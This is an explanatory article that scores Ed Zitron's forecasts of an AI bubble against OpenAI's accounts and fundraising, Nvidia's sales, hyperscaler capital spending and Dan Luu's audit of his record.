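# Ed Zitron's AI bubble predictions: criticism and track record

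## What has Ed Zitron predicted, and how can his predictions be scored?

Ed Zitron is a public relations executive, newsletter writer and podcaster who has argued since early 2024 that generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a financial bubble. He means that investment in the technology far exceeds what the business can ever earn, so funding and valuations must collapse. He ran a small PR firm called EZPR, which was based in Las Vegas according to Molloy (2025), writing in the newsletter *The Present Age*. Molloy also wrote that Zitron's own newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*, started with 300 readers. Tommy Craggs later reported in a *Wired* profile, excerpted in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* by the blogger Tsai (2026), that the newsletter had more than 80,000 subscribers and that Zitron's podcast, *Better Offline*, was among Spotify's top 20 technology shows. By August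 2026 the newsletter had nearly 115,000 subscribers, according to Zitron (2026), *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, which also describes PR as a job he no longer really does. His PR clients included some AI companies, and Longreads, in recommending the *Wired* profile, remarked that he doesn't hide this but rarely discusses it.

Other people take him seriously as an analyst. Bateman and Zitron's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (2025), a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, introduces him as "among the first to call AI a bubble" and describes his work on AI finances as required reading even for critics.

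### The argument

Zitron set out most of his case in March 2024, in *Have We Reached Peak AI?* He argued that the models are close to their limit, and that their confident false statements ("hallucinations") are permanent because they produce a best guess from their training data and know nothing. He also wrote that customers get little for their money. The accountancy firm KPMG had bought 47,000 discounted subscriptions to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, mainly so that staff could answer clients' questions about AI, and Salesforce's finance chief expected no material contribution from AI products that year. The only company he could find with a real gain was the payments firm Klarna, and that gain was an estimate. Because running the models costs more than such customers will pay, he argued, the AI companies depend on investors, who fund them on the promise of much better models. He predicted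 that when that promise fails, the funding will stop, usage will drop, and the cloud companies will be left with "acres of data centers" that nobody needs.

Zitron's AI predictions are part of his older complaint about the "Rot Economy", which Zitron (2024), in *The Rot-Com Bubble*, describes as a growth-at-all-costs mindset that makes businesses bigger and their products worse. On this view, the technology industry sells AI because it has run out of things people want.

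The last company in the chain is Nvidia, which makes most of the chips. In *AI Bubble 2027*, Zitron (2025) noted that seven technology companies made up 35% of the value of the US stock market, and that Nvidia was 19% of that, or close to 7% of the whole market. He wrote that this value depended on Nvidia selling more chips every quarter. In an episode of *Better Offline* transcribed by Metacast, he said he saw "no logical reason" to expect such growth to continue.

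Training is the computing work of building a model, and a company pays for it before the model earns anything. Inference is the computing work of running the finished model to answer users. Cost of revenue is the share of a company's costs that its accounts assign to serving customers. Gross margin is revenue minus cost of revenue, as a percentage of revenue. An operating loss is the amount by which all running costs, including research, exceed revenue, before financing and one-off accounting items. Suppose a company takes in $10 billion, spends $6 billion serving customers and spends another $12 billion on research, training and everything else. Its gross margin is a respectable 40% and its operating loss is $8 billion, so people can cite its accounts accurately to support either a favorable or an unfavorable view of the business.

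Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips and data centres. Most of it comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre operators, chiefly Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta.

The steps in Zitron's argument depend on one another. If models improve, customers may get more value, and if inference gets cheaper, serving them may stop losing money. According to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026), Zitron's emphasis moved from business arguments in 2024 and 2025 to allegations of outright fraud in 2026, while his conclusion stayed the same. A forecast can come true for reasons other than the ones its author gave, and a forecaster who changes the reasons but keeps the conclusion should get less credit if it comes true.

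### The forecasts

In the forecasts below, "dated" means that something should happen by a given time, "conditional" means that it should follow from some other event, and "open-ended" means that there is no deadline. An open-ended forecast can come true, but without a deadline it's hard to see how it could fail.

- March 2024 (dated, end of 2024): AI has "three quarters to prove itself before the apocalypse comes", Zitron wrote, the apocalypse being a collapse in usage and in the revenues of the biggest technology companies.
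- March 2024 (open-ended): in the same post, some AI company will "eventually" lose a copyright lawsuit and bring on a brutal reckoning for every industry that uses its models.
- Summer 2024 (open-ended): generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked", a line that The Argument quotes.
- 2024 (open-ended): a race to the bottom will "significantly hamper OpenAI's ability to expand revenue". The Hacker News commenter simianwords collected this one.
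- 2024 (dated, 2025): AI video "won't get truly fixed just by waiting a year", also from the collection by simianwords.
- November 2024 (open-ended): Meta is "kind of a dying company", and Google and Microsoft no longer know how to grow. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, takes this from a talk.
- 2025 (dated, 2029): OpenAI's own forecast of more than $125 billion in revenue in 2029 is not credible, as Zitron argued in *Reality Check*.
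- August 2025 (conditional, with a loose horizon of 18 months): CoreWeave, a data-centre company that supplies OpenAI, "will die", and OpenAI and Anthropic will find going public "nigh-on impossible". Zitron listed both among the conditions for the bubble to burst.
- January 2026 (open-ended): AI is in the "desperation phase" of the bubble, he said in IT Brew's *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*.
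- April 2026 (open-ended): "Things are beginning to unwind in the most annoying bubble in history", as quoted by The Argument.
- June 2026 (open-ended): the title of Zitron's *AI Is Slowing Down* (2026) is the claim.
- July 2026 (conditional): if OpenAI fails, the whole AI boom ends, much as the fall of Lehman Brothers exposed the banks in 2008. This comes from a Chinese summary of his essay "Let AI Burn", 財經會議圈's *大空頭1.5萬字長文引爭論*.
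- August 2026 (dated, August 2027, if one takes a joke as a forecast): asked to imagine what the models could do in a year, Zitron answered "the same thing, I guess?"
- 2026 (open-ended): without the financial engineering, large language models are "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry". He said so to *Vanity Fair*, in an interview that the blogger Nick Heer, in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, quotes.
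- November 2026 (open-ended): the bubble is "very much on the way" to bursting, according to Zitron (2026), in *Bursting Bubbles*.
- December 2026 (open-ended): nine companies carry $4 trillion of "time-bombs" in the form of spending commitments. Zitron (2026), in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, drew partly on Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. He wrote that nobody knows when the bombs might go off.

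Critics quote two more predictions without giving dates. Tsai reproduces an entry from Luu's audit in which Zitron expected Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, to be sold at a fire-sale price and thought even $10 billion implausible. Luu also quotes him calling Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant by the end of the year "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired".

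Zitron made his plainest forecast when someone asked him to guess when the bubble would pop. He answered, in another entry that Tsai reproduces, "No later than Q2 2026". That quarter ended on 30 June 2026, and on 20 November Zitron wrote that "the bubble is yet to burst", so the forecast failed by his own account. The question did invite a guess, but "no later than" is a strong phrase to attach to one. His August 2025 definition describes bursting as a series of events that could take upwards of a year, and one could argue that the series had begun by June, but that wouldn't mean the bubble had popped by then.

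### Luu's audit

Luu, who had earlier graded the predictions of well-known futurists, published his audit of Zitron in September 2026, prompted by a Reddit post mocking Zitron's record. Luu could not tell whether the post's author had chosen the predictions without bias, though he doesn't think they were particularly bad by Zitron's standards. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions that didn't favor right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He discarded items where he thought ChatGPT had misread a post, most of which would have counted against Zitron. He also dropped predictions that were unfalsifiable or true almost by definition, such as the one that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. Luu pointed out that the Reddit critic had wrongly counted that one as a failed prediction of collapse. He found nearly all the remaining predictions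 wrong, in both reasoning and result.

ChatGPT's list is not a random sample and plausibly overrepresents bold, much-quoted predictions, which are probably less accurate than average. Luu was the only scorer, and he writes about Zitron with open contempt. He says the post almost certainly contains multiple errors, because a long run of bad reasoning makes a reader sloppy, and that doing the job well would take a team rating the items independently. He has already corrected one entry, which he had taken to be about OpenAI's GPT-5 model when it was probably about the earlier GPT-4.5. In his favour, he reports no particular financial stake in AI beyond index funds and some small early investments, and he gave another technology forecaster, Steve Yegge, good marks in a similar exercise.

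Luu could score only predictions that had already resolved, a limit that even the most careful audit would share. A predicted crash can't count as a hit until it happens, while every deadline that passes before then counts as a miss. An audit in 2026 would therefore look much the same whether the bubble bursts in 2028 or never does. The misses still count, because Zitron chose to give dates, but they are better evidence of how well he can time a crash than of whether one will come.

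### Putting a number on it

The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. A 99% forecast of something that doesn't happen scores (0.99 − 0)² = 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

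A near-certain truism, forecast at 99.9%, scores (0.999 − 1)², or 0.000001, when it comes true. Averaging nine of those with the one confident failure gives about 0.098, far better than the coin-flipper's score, even though the forecaster was wrong about the only thing in doubt. Luu was therefore right to drop the truisms, which would have improved Zitron's score without helping anyone judge whether to believe the next forecast.

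Zitron doesn't give probabilities, so scoring him means inferring them from his wording, which can be read in different ways. Luu puts some of the fiercer statements at 99.9999% or more, reasoning that a person who calls a target a firing offence must be very sure that the company will miss it. That may be right, or it may just be how Zitron talks. His forecast of "No later than Q2 2026" was wrong, but the penalty depends on how the reader interprets it. It is 0.98 if he meant 99%, and 0.49 if Zitron, who had been asked to guess, meant 70%. Open-ended forecasts get no score, because there is no date on which to record that they failed.

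### Early or wrong

According to Heer, when *Vanity Fair* asked Zitron about his wrong predictions since 2024, he answered that he had learned a lot in those two years. He has certainly covered more subjects, and mentions having had to learn about economics, power and construction. Heer objects that Luu's list of failures runs up to November 2025, well into those two years. The natural test is whether Zitron's later forecasts with specific dates are more accurate than his earlier ones, but he has made very few since November 2025.

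That is partly deliberate. Luu quotes Zitron as deciding that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time" and that it is better to state the terms on which the bubble would pop, though he stood by his prediction. A date is of little use without a definition of "pop", and in August 2025 Zitron supplied one: big tech pulls back, investment dries up, and AI companies wither because they "can't raise more money, can't go public, and can't sell to anybody". Readers can check whether those things have happened, but without a deadline they can never prove the forecast wrong. Luu suspects that Zitron changed his method because he had been wrong so often.

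His readers also offer a simpler defence: he is early, not wrong. Zitron complains that anyone who calls a bubble early hears that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". The complaint is fair when applied to markets, because prices can stay too high for years. A Hacker News user replying to simianwords argued that since nobody can time the pop, Zitron's analysis matters and his predictions don't. But the defence doesn't help his claims about the technology. If he said that models could not get much better and they then did, a later crash would not make that claim true. For his financial predictions, the defence is weak because it can be made indefinitely. Luu draws a comparison with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who forecast mass starvation in 1968 and said in 2015 that his language would now be "even more apocalyptic".

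To make "early" testable, Zitron would need to name a date after which he would accept that he was wrong, and say how far the industry must shrink. If a crash comes and the industry settles at around $30 billion a year, the figure he gave *Vanity Fair*, "early" would be a reasonable description. If it settles at several times that size, he will have been right that prices would drop but wrong about how large an industry would remain.

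Zitron came closest to giving a date in August 2025, when he cited the venture capitalist Jon Sakoda's estimate that the industry would run out of money in six quarters at the then-current pace of investment. Zitron calculated that this meant "around February 2027 for things to have truly collapsed".

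## Has OpenAI run out of money or stopped growing?

Zitron's July 2024 article *How Does OpenAI Survive?* listed what OpenAI would have to do to "survive for longer than two years". The press estimates he relied on put its revenue at $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion a year and its losses at about $5 billion. He wrote that OpenAI would have to "raise more money than any startup has ever raised in history", and keep doing so. It would also have to manage its relationship with Microsoft, which it both depended on and competed with, cut the cost of its models enormously, and find new uses for them that would automate whole jobs. He estimated that it needed $20 billion within two years "to even stay in the game" and another $20 billion to get any further.

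Zitron also wrote in the essay, "What I am not saying is that OpenAI will for sure collapse". He claimed that OpenAI would either collapse or raise far more money, so the Reddit critic had scored only half of his claim. Zitron expected the next round to succeed, writing in July that he believed OpenAI would raise "another huge, industry-defining round", and a few months later, in *OpenAI Is A Bad Business*, that it "will likely prevail and raise this round".

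Luu reasonably left the either-or claim out of his audit as a near-truism, since OpenAI itself expected its costs to exceed its revenue. But Zitron also made a riskier claim in the essay, that raising such sums several times over was "possible, but very, very unlikely". By July 2026, when his two years were up, OpenAI had announced rounds worth about $169 billion, more than eight times the amount he said it needed. The either-or claim came true, but he was wrong about how likely OpenAI was to raise the money. In the same essay, he also predicted that a "race to the bottom" on price would hold back OpenAI's revenue.

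### How much OpenAI loses

In June 2026 Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025, and the *Financial Times* verified them. The main figures, from Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, are these:

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
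| Total costs and expenses | 12.48 | 34.00 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Net loss, whole group | 8.84 | 60.35 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 5.09 | 38.53 |

Just over half of the 2025 costs, $17.2 billion, went to Microsoft, mostly for computing.

The 2025 net loss is so much larger than the operating loss because OpenAI converted that year from a non-profit into a for-profit company. Investors held interests that could turn into shares, which OpenAI recorded as a liability. As the company became more valuable, the liability rose, and OpenAI recorded a loss of $41.55 billion, although no cash left the company. Smaller items such as interest brought the group's net loss to $60.35 billion. OpenAI then assigned $21.82 billion of that to other owners with stakes in the group, which left $38.53 billion for OpenAI itself. Zitron described this last step as "removing" costs and, for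 2024, said it was unclear what it meant, but it is ordinary accounting for a group with several sets of owners.

His headline figure, a nearly eightfold rise in losses, comes from the bottom row, so it mostly reflects the conversion. The operating loss grew by a factor of about 2.4 while revenue grew by a factor of 3.5. OpenAI's operating loss per dollar of revenue therefore fell from $2.37 in 2024 to $1.60 in 2025.

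Gizmodo wrote that the *Financial Times* "seemed less alarmed than Zitron". The newspaper's journalists excluded the conversion charge and other non-cash expenses and arrived at a loss of about $8 billion, according to the newsletter article *OpenAI “Lost” $38.5 Billion Last Year*. Non-cash expenses usually include staff pay in shares. The $8 billion is therefore a fair guide to how fast OpenAI used up cash in 2025, but it understates what the business cost its owners, since new shares for staff dilute everyone else's.

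By any of these measures, Zitron was right that OpenAI loses a lot of money, and its losses have grown since. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* figure of $13.5 billion for the operating loss in the latest quarter alone. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, more than it had planned.

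### Who has paid for it

OpenAI has covered these losses with other people's money, as Zitron said it would have to. Its valuation rose at each round:

| Date | Transaction | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Insiders sold existing shares | $80 billion |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion round | $157 billion |
| March 2025 | $40 billion round, payable in stages | $300 billion |
| March 2026 | $122 billion round, partly conditional | $852 billion |
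| August 2026 | Share buyback | $852 billion |
| November 2026 | $11 billion first payment, in a round of up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion |

Two of these transactions raised no new capital. When insiders sell shares, the buyers pay the insiders, and in a buyback, the company pays the shareholders who sell.

The amounts announced for the others include money that investors had promised but not yet paid. Zitron raised this problem in 2024 about Microsoft's $10 billion investment from 2023. He cited a Semafor report that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the investment by November 2023, and that a large part of it was credit for Microsoft's cloud services. The $122 billion in the March 2026 round was also committed capital. Amazon committed the largest share, $50 billion, but was to pay $15 billion at first, with the rest dependent on conditions.

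At the end of 2025, OpenAI had just over $50 billion in assets, nearly half of it cash. In December 2026, a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If OpenAI can spend all of that, the money would last almost three years at the current rate of $45 billion a year. If it can spend only half, roughly the share of its assets that was cash at the end of 2025, the money would last about 17 months. Either way, OpenAI should still have money in February 2027, the month by which Zitron had calculated things would "have truly collapsed".

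Zitron's longer-range argument is harder to dismiss. In *The Silicon Valley Bubble (Part 1)* he wrote that OpenAI needs $865 billion over four years to meet its commitments, and that only the public markets can supply it. That is more than $200 billion a year, well above the largest round it has ever raised. Whether OpenAI needs that much depends on how binding the commitments are, and it has already scaled back once. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030, after Sam Altman, its chief executive, had talked of commitments of $1.4 trillion. The cut supports Zitron's claim that the original plans were unaffordable, but it also makes a collapse less likely, because OpenAI needs less money to survive if it can shrink its plans.

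### Have investors refused?

For most of the period OpenAI kept growing, and Landymore notes that it usually had little trouble raising more than it aimed for. But in September 2026 it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and when demand fell short it cut the target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By 6 November it had received about $11 billion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 金融界's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026). The investors in that first payment included the fund managers Coatue and T. Rowe Price.

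Reports disagree on how much OpenAI raised in the round. A post carried in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited CNBC for $15 billion on 12 November, but the *Financial Times* still put the total at about $11 billion on 1 December. By then OpenAI had extended the deadline for investors to commit, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026). One adviser told the newspaper that no wealthy client was interested, and that it had taken "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors to get the round done. Others complained that they could not see the company's underlying finances.

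Earlier in 2026, in remarks quoted by the Miami Herald, Zitron said that OpenAI and Anthropic would both come asking for money "at precisely the moment that everybody will be cutting back". That describes OpenAI's situation in November well, when AI shares were falling and investors had turned cautious. He was wrong about Anthropic, which went public the same month in the largest share offering on record.

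Still, investors have haggled with OpenAI but haven't refused to fund it. The new valuation is 47% above the one in March, and $11 billion is a very large sum, though it covers only about three months of OpenAI's cash burn. Zitron's claim will look much stronger if the round closes well short of $20 billion or the next one has to be at a lower valuation.

The other way for OpenAI to raise money on this scale is to list on the stock market. In 2024 Zitron asked how it could ever do so, given that Altman had said a year earlier that its structure ruled it out. The 2025 conversion changed that structure. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted an S-1 but had not decided on timing. OpenAI has since postponed the listing, to the first half of 2027 according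 to the *Financial Times*.

Zitron's August 2025 forecast that both OpenAI and Anthropic would find going public "nigh-on impossible" was therefore wrong about Anthropic and remains untested for OpenAI. In August 2026 he argued in his newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*, that if Anthropic went public with horrifying accounts, OpenAI would hardly fare better. Anthropic priced its shares below early expectations, but by 4 December they were trading 45% above the offer price. But an investor in both companies told the *Financial Times* that the "biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI", presumably because anyone who wants to invest in an AI company can now choose one with published accounts.

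### Has growth stopped?

In *Reality Check*, published in spring 2025, Zitron ridiculed revenue forecasts that OpenAI had given investors: $13 billion in 2025, $29 billion in 2026, $54 billion in 2027, $86 billion in 2028 and $125 billion in 2029. He asked "How? How?" and wrote that there was reason to doubt even the 2025 figure. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, almost exactly as forecast. It also beat an internal target of $10 billion, according to *OpenAI's 2025 Financial Leak Shows $34B in Spending Against $13B Revenue*.

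Zitron was right about one important part of the forecast. It included $3 billion from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for the user, and that money seemed to come entirely from the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Zitron wrote that he would be "stunned" if SoftBank used that much in a year. The leaked accounts show that SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025, but revenue from other customers made up the shortfall.

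Zitron was harshest about a forecast he called "so egregious that I am surprised it's not some kind of financial crime". This appears to be an earlier version, from autumn 2024, in which OpenAI expected revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2029. OpenAI beat the 2025 figure by about $1.5 billion, and Luu counts the forecast as achieved so far. Zitron could yet be right about the 2029 figure, which is three years off.

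The 2026 forecast of $29 billion also looks safe. OpenAI told investors that revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, so second-quarter revenue was about $6.7 billion. If the fourth quarter matches the third, revenue for the last three quarters of the year will total nearly $27 billion. OpenAI would then meet the forecast with first-quarter revenue of a little over $2 billion, less than its quarterly average in 2025.

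OpenAI's revenue growth stalled after September. Companies like OpenAI often report a "run rate", the revenue of a short period scaled up to a full year. *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate rose from about $20 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $40 billion by mid-August 2026. It then reached roughly $50 billion. Forlini, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that it was the same at the end of November as at the end of September, and about 20% below what OpenAI had expected, which implies a target of around $62 billion.

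A run rate is an imprecise measure of revenue. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes it as income from current subscriptions plus a projection of how much customers will use the products over a year. In September OpenAI told investors that the figure would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them the month before. Zitron has long complained that reporters repeat such numbers too trustingly, and his complaint is reasonable here. But rapid growth is enough to explain the gap between the $20 billion rate at the end of 2025 and the $13.07 billion booked for that year, because a company that is growing quickly always ends the year at a higher rate than its average.

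Two flat months are weak evidence that growth has ended. OpenAI's growth had slowed when Zitron published *AI Is Slowing Down* in June 2026, but the company says its enterprise run rate doubled in the third quarter and that advertising is "scaling rapidly". OpenAI is counting heavily on advertising. According to the Miami Herald article, it forecasts advertising revenue of $2.4 billion in 2026 and $102 billion by 2030. Zitron finds that jump inexplicable, and it is steep. By comparison, Meta, with billions of users, took in about $196 billion from advertising in 2025.

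The plateau is also weak evidence for Zitron's price-war forecast. He made it when OpenAI's revenue was about $4 billion a year, and revenue more than tripled the following year. Reports on the autumn of 2026 attribute the plateau to the poor reception of the GPT-6.2 model, customers who have not increased their spending, and competition from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. Competition was part of his reasoning, so he deserves some credit, but none of the reports describes OpenAI cutting prices until its revenue stopped growing.

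The OpenAI revenue forecasts that Zitron ridiculed will become harder to meet. If the company's revenue run rate stays at $50 billion throughout 2027, it will fall about $4 billion short of the $54 billion forecast for that year and miss one of these forecasts for the first time. To reach the $125 billion forecast for 2029, it would need two and a half times its current run rate.

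## Has spending on Nvidia chips and data centres fallen?

OpenAI's plateau also worries investors in other companies, because so many of them depend on OpenAI's payments. Zitron argues that a few hyperscalers buy most of Nvidia's chips, and that much of the demand for those chips comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which can rent computing power only while investors keep funding them. Smaller data-centre companies such as CoreWeave borrow to buy chips, relying on contracts with the same customers. If OpenAI stopped paying, the smaller companies could not repay their lenders, the hyperscalers would have more capacity than they needed, and Nvidia would lose orders. The collapse could also begin if a hyperscaler decided it had built enough. Nvidia's growth would then slow, its shares would fall, and investors would become less willing to fund AI companies.

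In *AI Bubble 2027*, written in August 2025, Zitron listed events that he thought would have to happen for the AI era to be "truly done":

| Condition | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's growth slows | Not yet: revenue doubled in a year, but the company's own forecast implies a slowdown |
| Funding for AI companies starts to dry up | Not yet: OpenAI has lowered its target but is still raising billions |
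| OpenAI or Anthropic collapses | No: Anthropic went public in November |
| A hyperscaler ends its spending spree, at least partly because it has "built enough" | No: all four are spending more than a year ago |
| AI start-ups start dying, at valuations too high for anyone to buy them | Doubtful: Cursor found a buyer at $60 billion |
| CoreWeave dies | No, though its shares have fallen sharply |
| The Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, fails, or OpenAI can't pay for it | OpenAI's revenue has reached the level he thought it would need |

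Luu reports the Cursor price, which is six times the figure Zitron had thought implausible. One sale is weak evidence about the many smaller start-ups, but Zitron had written that their valuations made it impossible for them "to ever sell or go public".

For Abilene, Zitron calculated that OpenAI would need more than $4 billion of revenue a month, plus outside money, to pay Oracle $30 billion a year by 2028. OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion is $4.2 billion a month, so it has reached that level before 2028, although it has many other bills to pay.

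CoreWeave's immediate problem in 2025 was a data centre in Denton, Texas. Zitron wrote that CoreWeave had to finish it by October, when payments from OpenAI and repayments on a multi-billion-dollar loan were due to start. More than a year later, CoreWeave is still in business. Zitron's rough timeframe of 18 months ends in February 2027.

### Nvidia's sales

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Its operating income rose from $36.0 billion to $77.5 billion. Zitron had called a slowdown "inevitable" and wrote that the AI story would crumble once it came. He will eventually be right about the slowdown, because no company can double its sales every year for long, but anyone who acted on his warning in 2025 did so before Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled.

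Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter gives Zitron better evidence. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion, up 12%, but the quarter is a week longer than usual, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Weekly revenue would rise from about $8.9 billion to about $9.3 billion, which is growth of roughly 4%, down from 20% the quarter before. The forecast assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China, and companies often forecast cautiously, so the result may well be higher. If it isn't, Nvidia's growth will have slowed abruptly, and it will be possible to check whether the AI story crumbles too.

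Zitron's claim about who buys the chips is still true, but only just. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, or 56%. The growth rates imply that their share was about 69% a year earlier. The other $47.5 billion, nearly triple the previous year's figure, came from smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses. Nvidia now depends less on a few giants, but that may not make it safer, because the fast-growing group presumably includes companies like CoreWeave, which have far less cash than Microsoft and sell to some of the same AI companies.

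Nvidia's figures are in some doubt. On 4 December the company missed the deadline for filing its full quarterly report, after finding weaknesses in its financial controls. It is also re-examining certain shipments of export-controlled products in Taiwan and any accounting consequences, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is looking into Nvidia's accounting too. A source cited in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) said that inquiry was at an early stage and might not lead to charges. Nvidia may yet have to correct some numbers, but its largest customers publish their own accounts, which also show a steep rise in spending.

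### What the hyperscalers spend

The blogger Charles Fitzgerald compiles the four companies' capital expenditure every quarter. These figures, in billions of dollars, come from his *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The Microsoft amounts for the quarter are his total minus the other three companies' amounts.

| Company | Third quarter 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Guidance for 2026, given in January | Guidance for 2026, given in October |
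|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | +114% | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | about 45 | about +30% | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210 | +84% | 640 or more | 720–740 |

The four spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their guidance for 2026 is nearly three times as much. None has given a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

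Zitron's condition was that one of the companies would stop spending and say so. The opposite has happened since he set it. Alphabet alone has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, and another $152 billion in leases that haven't started and other obligations. Nvidia has raised its commitments to its own suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion. Zitron calls obligations like these "time-bombs". They make a sudden fall in spending less likely, but a fall in demand would be more expensive because the companies would still owe the money.

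### Are Meta, Google and Microsoft dying?

In the November 2024 talk in which he called Meta "kind of a dying company", Zitron argued that the technology giants were forcing AI into everything because they had no other way to grow. His evidence against Meta included a fall in Facebook's monthly users as estimated by the web-traffic firm Similarweb. Luu objects that such outside estimates are very inaccurate, that most others showed Facebook growing, and that Meta's own figures generally show rising use of its products. He also compiled the companies' results by calendar year, which give these growth rates:

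| Company | Revenue, 2024 | Revenue, 2025 | Revenue, first half of 2026 | Operating profit, 2024 | Operating profit, 2025 | Operating profit, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 22% | 30% | 48% | 20% | 10% |
| Alphabet | 14% | 15% | 23% | 33% | 15% | 30% |
| Microsoft | 15% | 17% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 19% |

All three companies' revenue grew faster in the first half of 2026 than in the year when Zitron said they had forgotten how to grow.

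In the next quarter, Meta's revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion, while its operating income fell 37% to $13.0 billion (Meta, 2026). Operating income fell because of a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with US state attorneys general (杨, 2026). Without the charge, it would have risen by about 11%. Meta's apps had 3.64 billion daily users, 3% more than a year earlier, and it showed more advertisements at higher prices. AI spending is making Meta's profits grow much more slowly than its sales, but these results don't suggest that the company is dying.

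Zitron might answer that AI companies' spending now inflates the growth. This can be checked for Microsoft, because OpenAI's accounts show $17.2 billion of costs going to Microsoft in 2025, when Microsoft's revenue was $305 billion. Without that money, Microsoft's revenue would still have grown by about 10% that year. Losing OpenAI as a customer would hurt Microsoft, but most of its business would continue.

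### Whether the spending pays off

Nvidia's sales show how much its customers are spending on its products, so they are enough to refute a forecast that this spending will fall, for the period they cover. They can't refute Zitron's deeper claim that the buyers won't earn their money back, because that depends on what the chips bring in over several years. Makers of telecoms equipment had record sales in 2000, shortly before many of their customers went bankrupt.

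The buyers' profits aren't conclusive either, because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its working life. Servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Alphabet's technical investment in the third quarter, and Alphabet generally depreciates them over six years. If Alphabet invested $200 billion in a year, about $130 billion would go on such equipment, reducing profits by only about $22 billion in each of the six years. Alphabet's profits can therefore keep rising for some time after it has bought too much.

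Free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure, reflects higher spending immediately. Fitzgerald says the four companies' combined free cash flow fell to $62 billion over the past twelve months, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, though a fine and inventory costs contributed at Alphabet. Microsoft did better, with cash flow well above forecasts, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026).

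One would expect negative cash flow in the middle of a building programme, whether or not the programme turns out to be wise. Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Meta concedes that Muse, its personal agent, takes a lot of computing to run, and is relying on a tenfold improvement in efficiency within a year to help make it profitable. If those forecasts prove wrong, Zitron's argument about returns will be much stronger.

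### Is AI debt like subprime mortgages?

Companies that spend more cash than they generate have to use up their savings or raise money, much of it as debt. In his essay "The Subprime Data Center Crisis", Zitron compared this borrowing to the mortgages behind the 2008 financial crisis.

In the years before 2008, lenders gave mortgages to people who could repay them only if house prices kept rising. Banks packaged the loans into securities, and many of the institutions that held these had borrowed heavily, often for short periods. When house prices fell, the holders had to sell their securities, which pushed prices down further, and lenders stopped trusting even sound borrowers.

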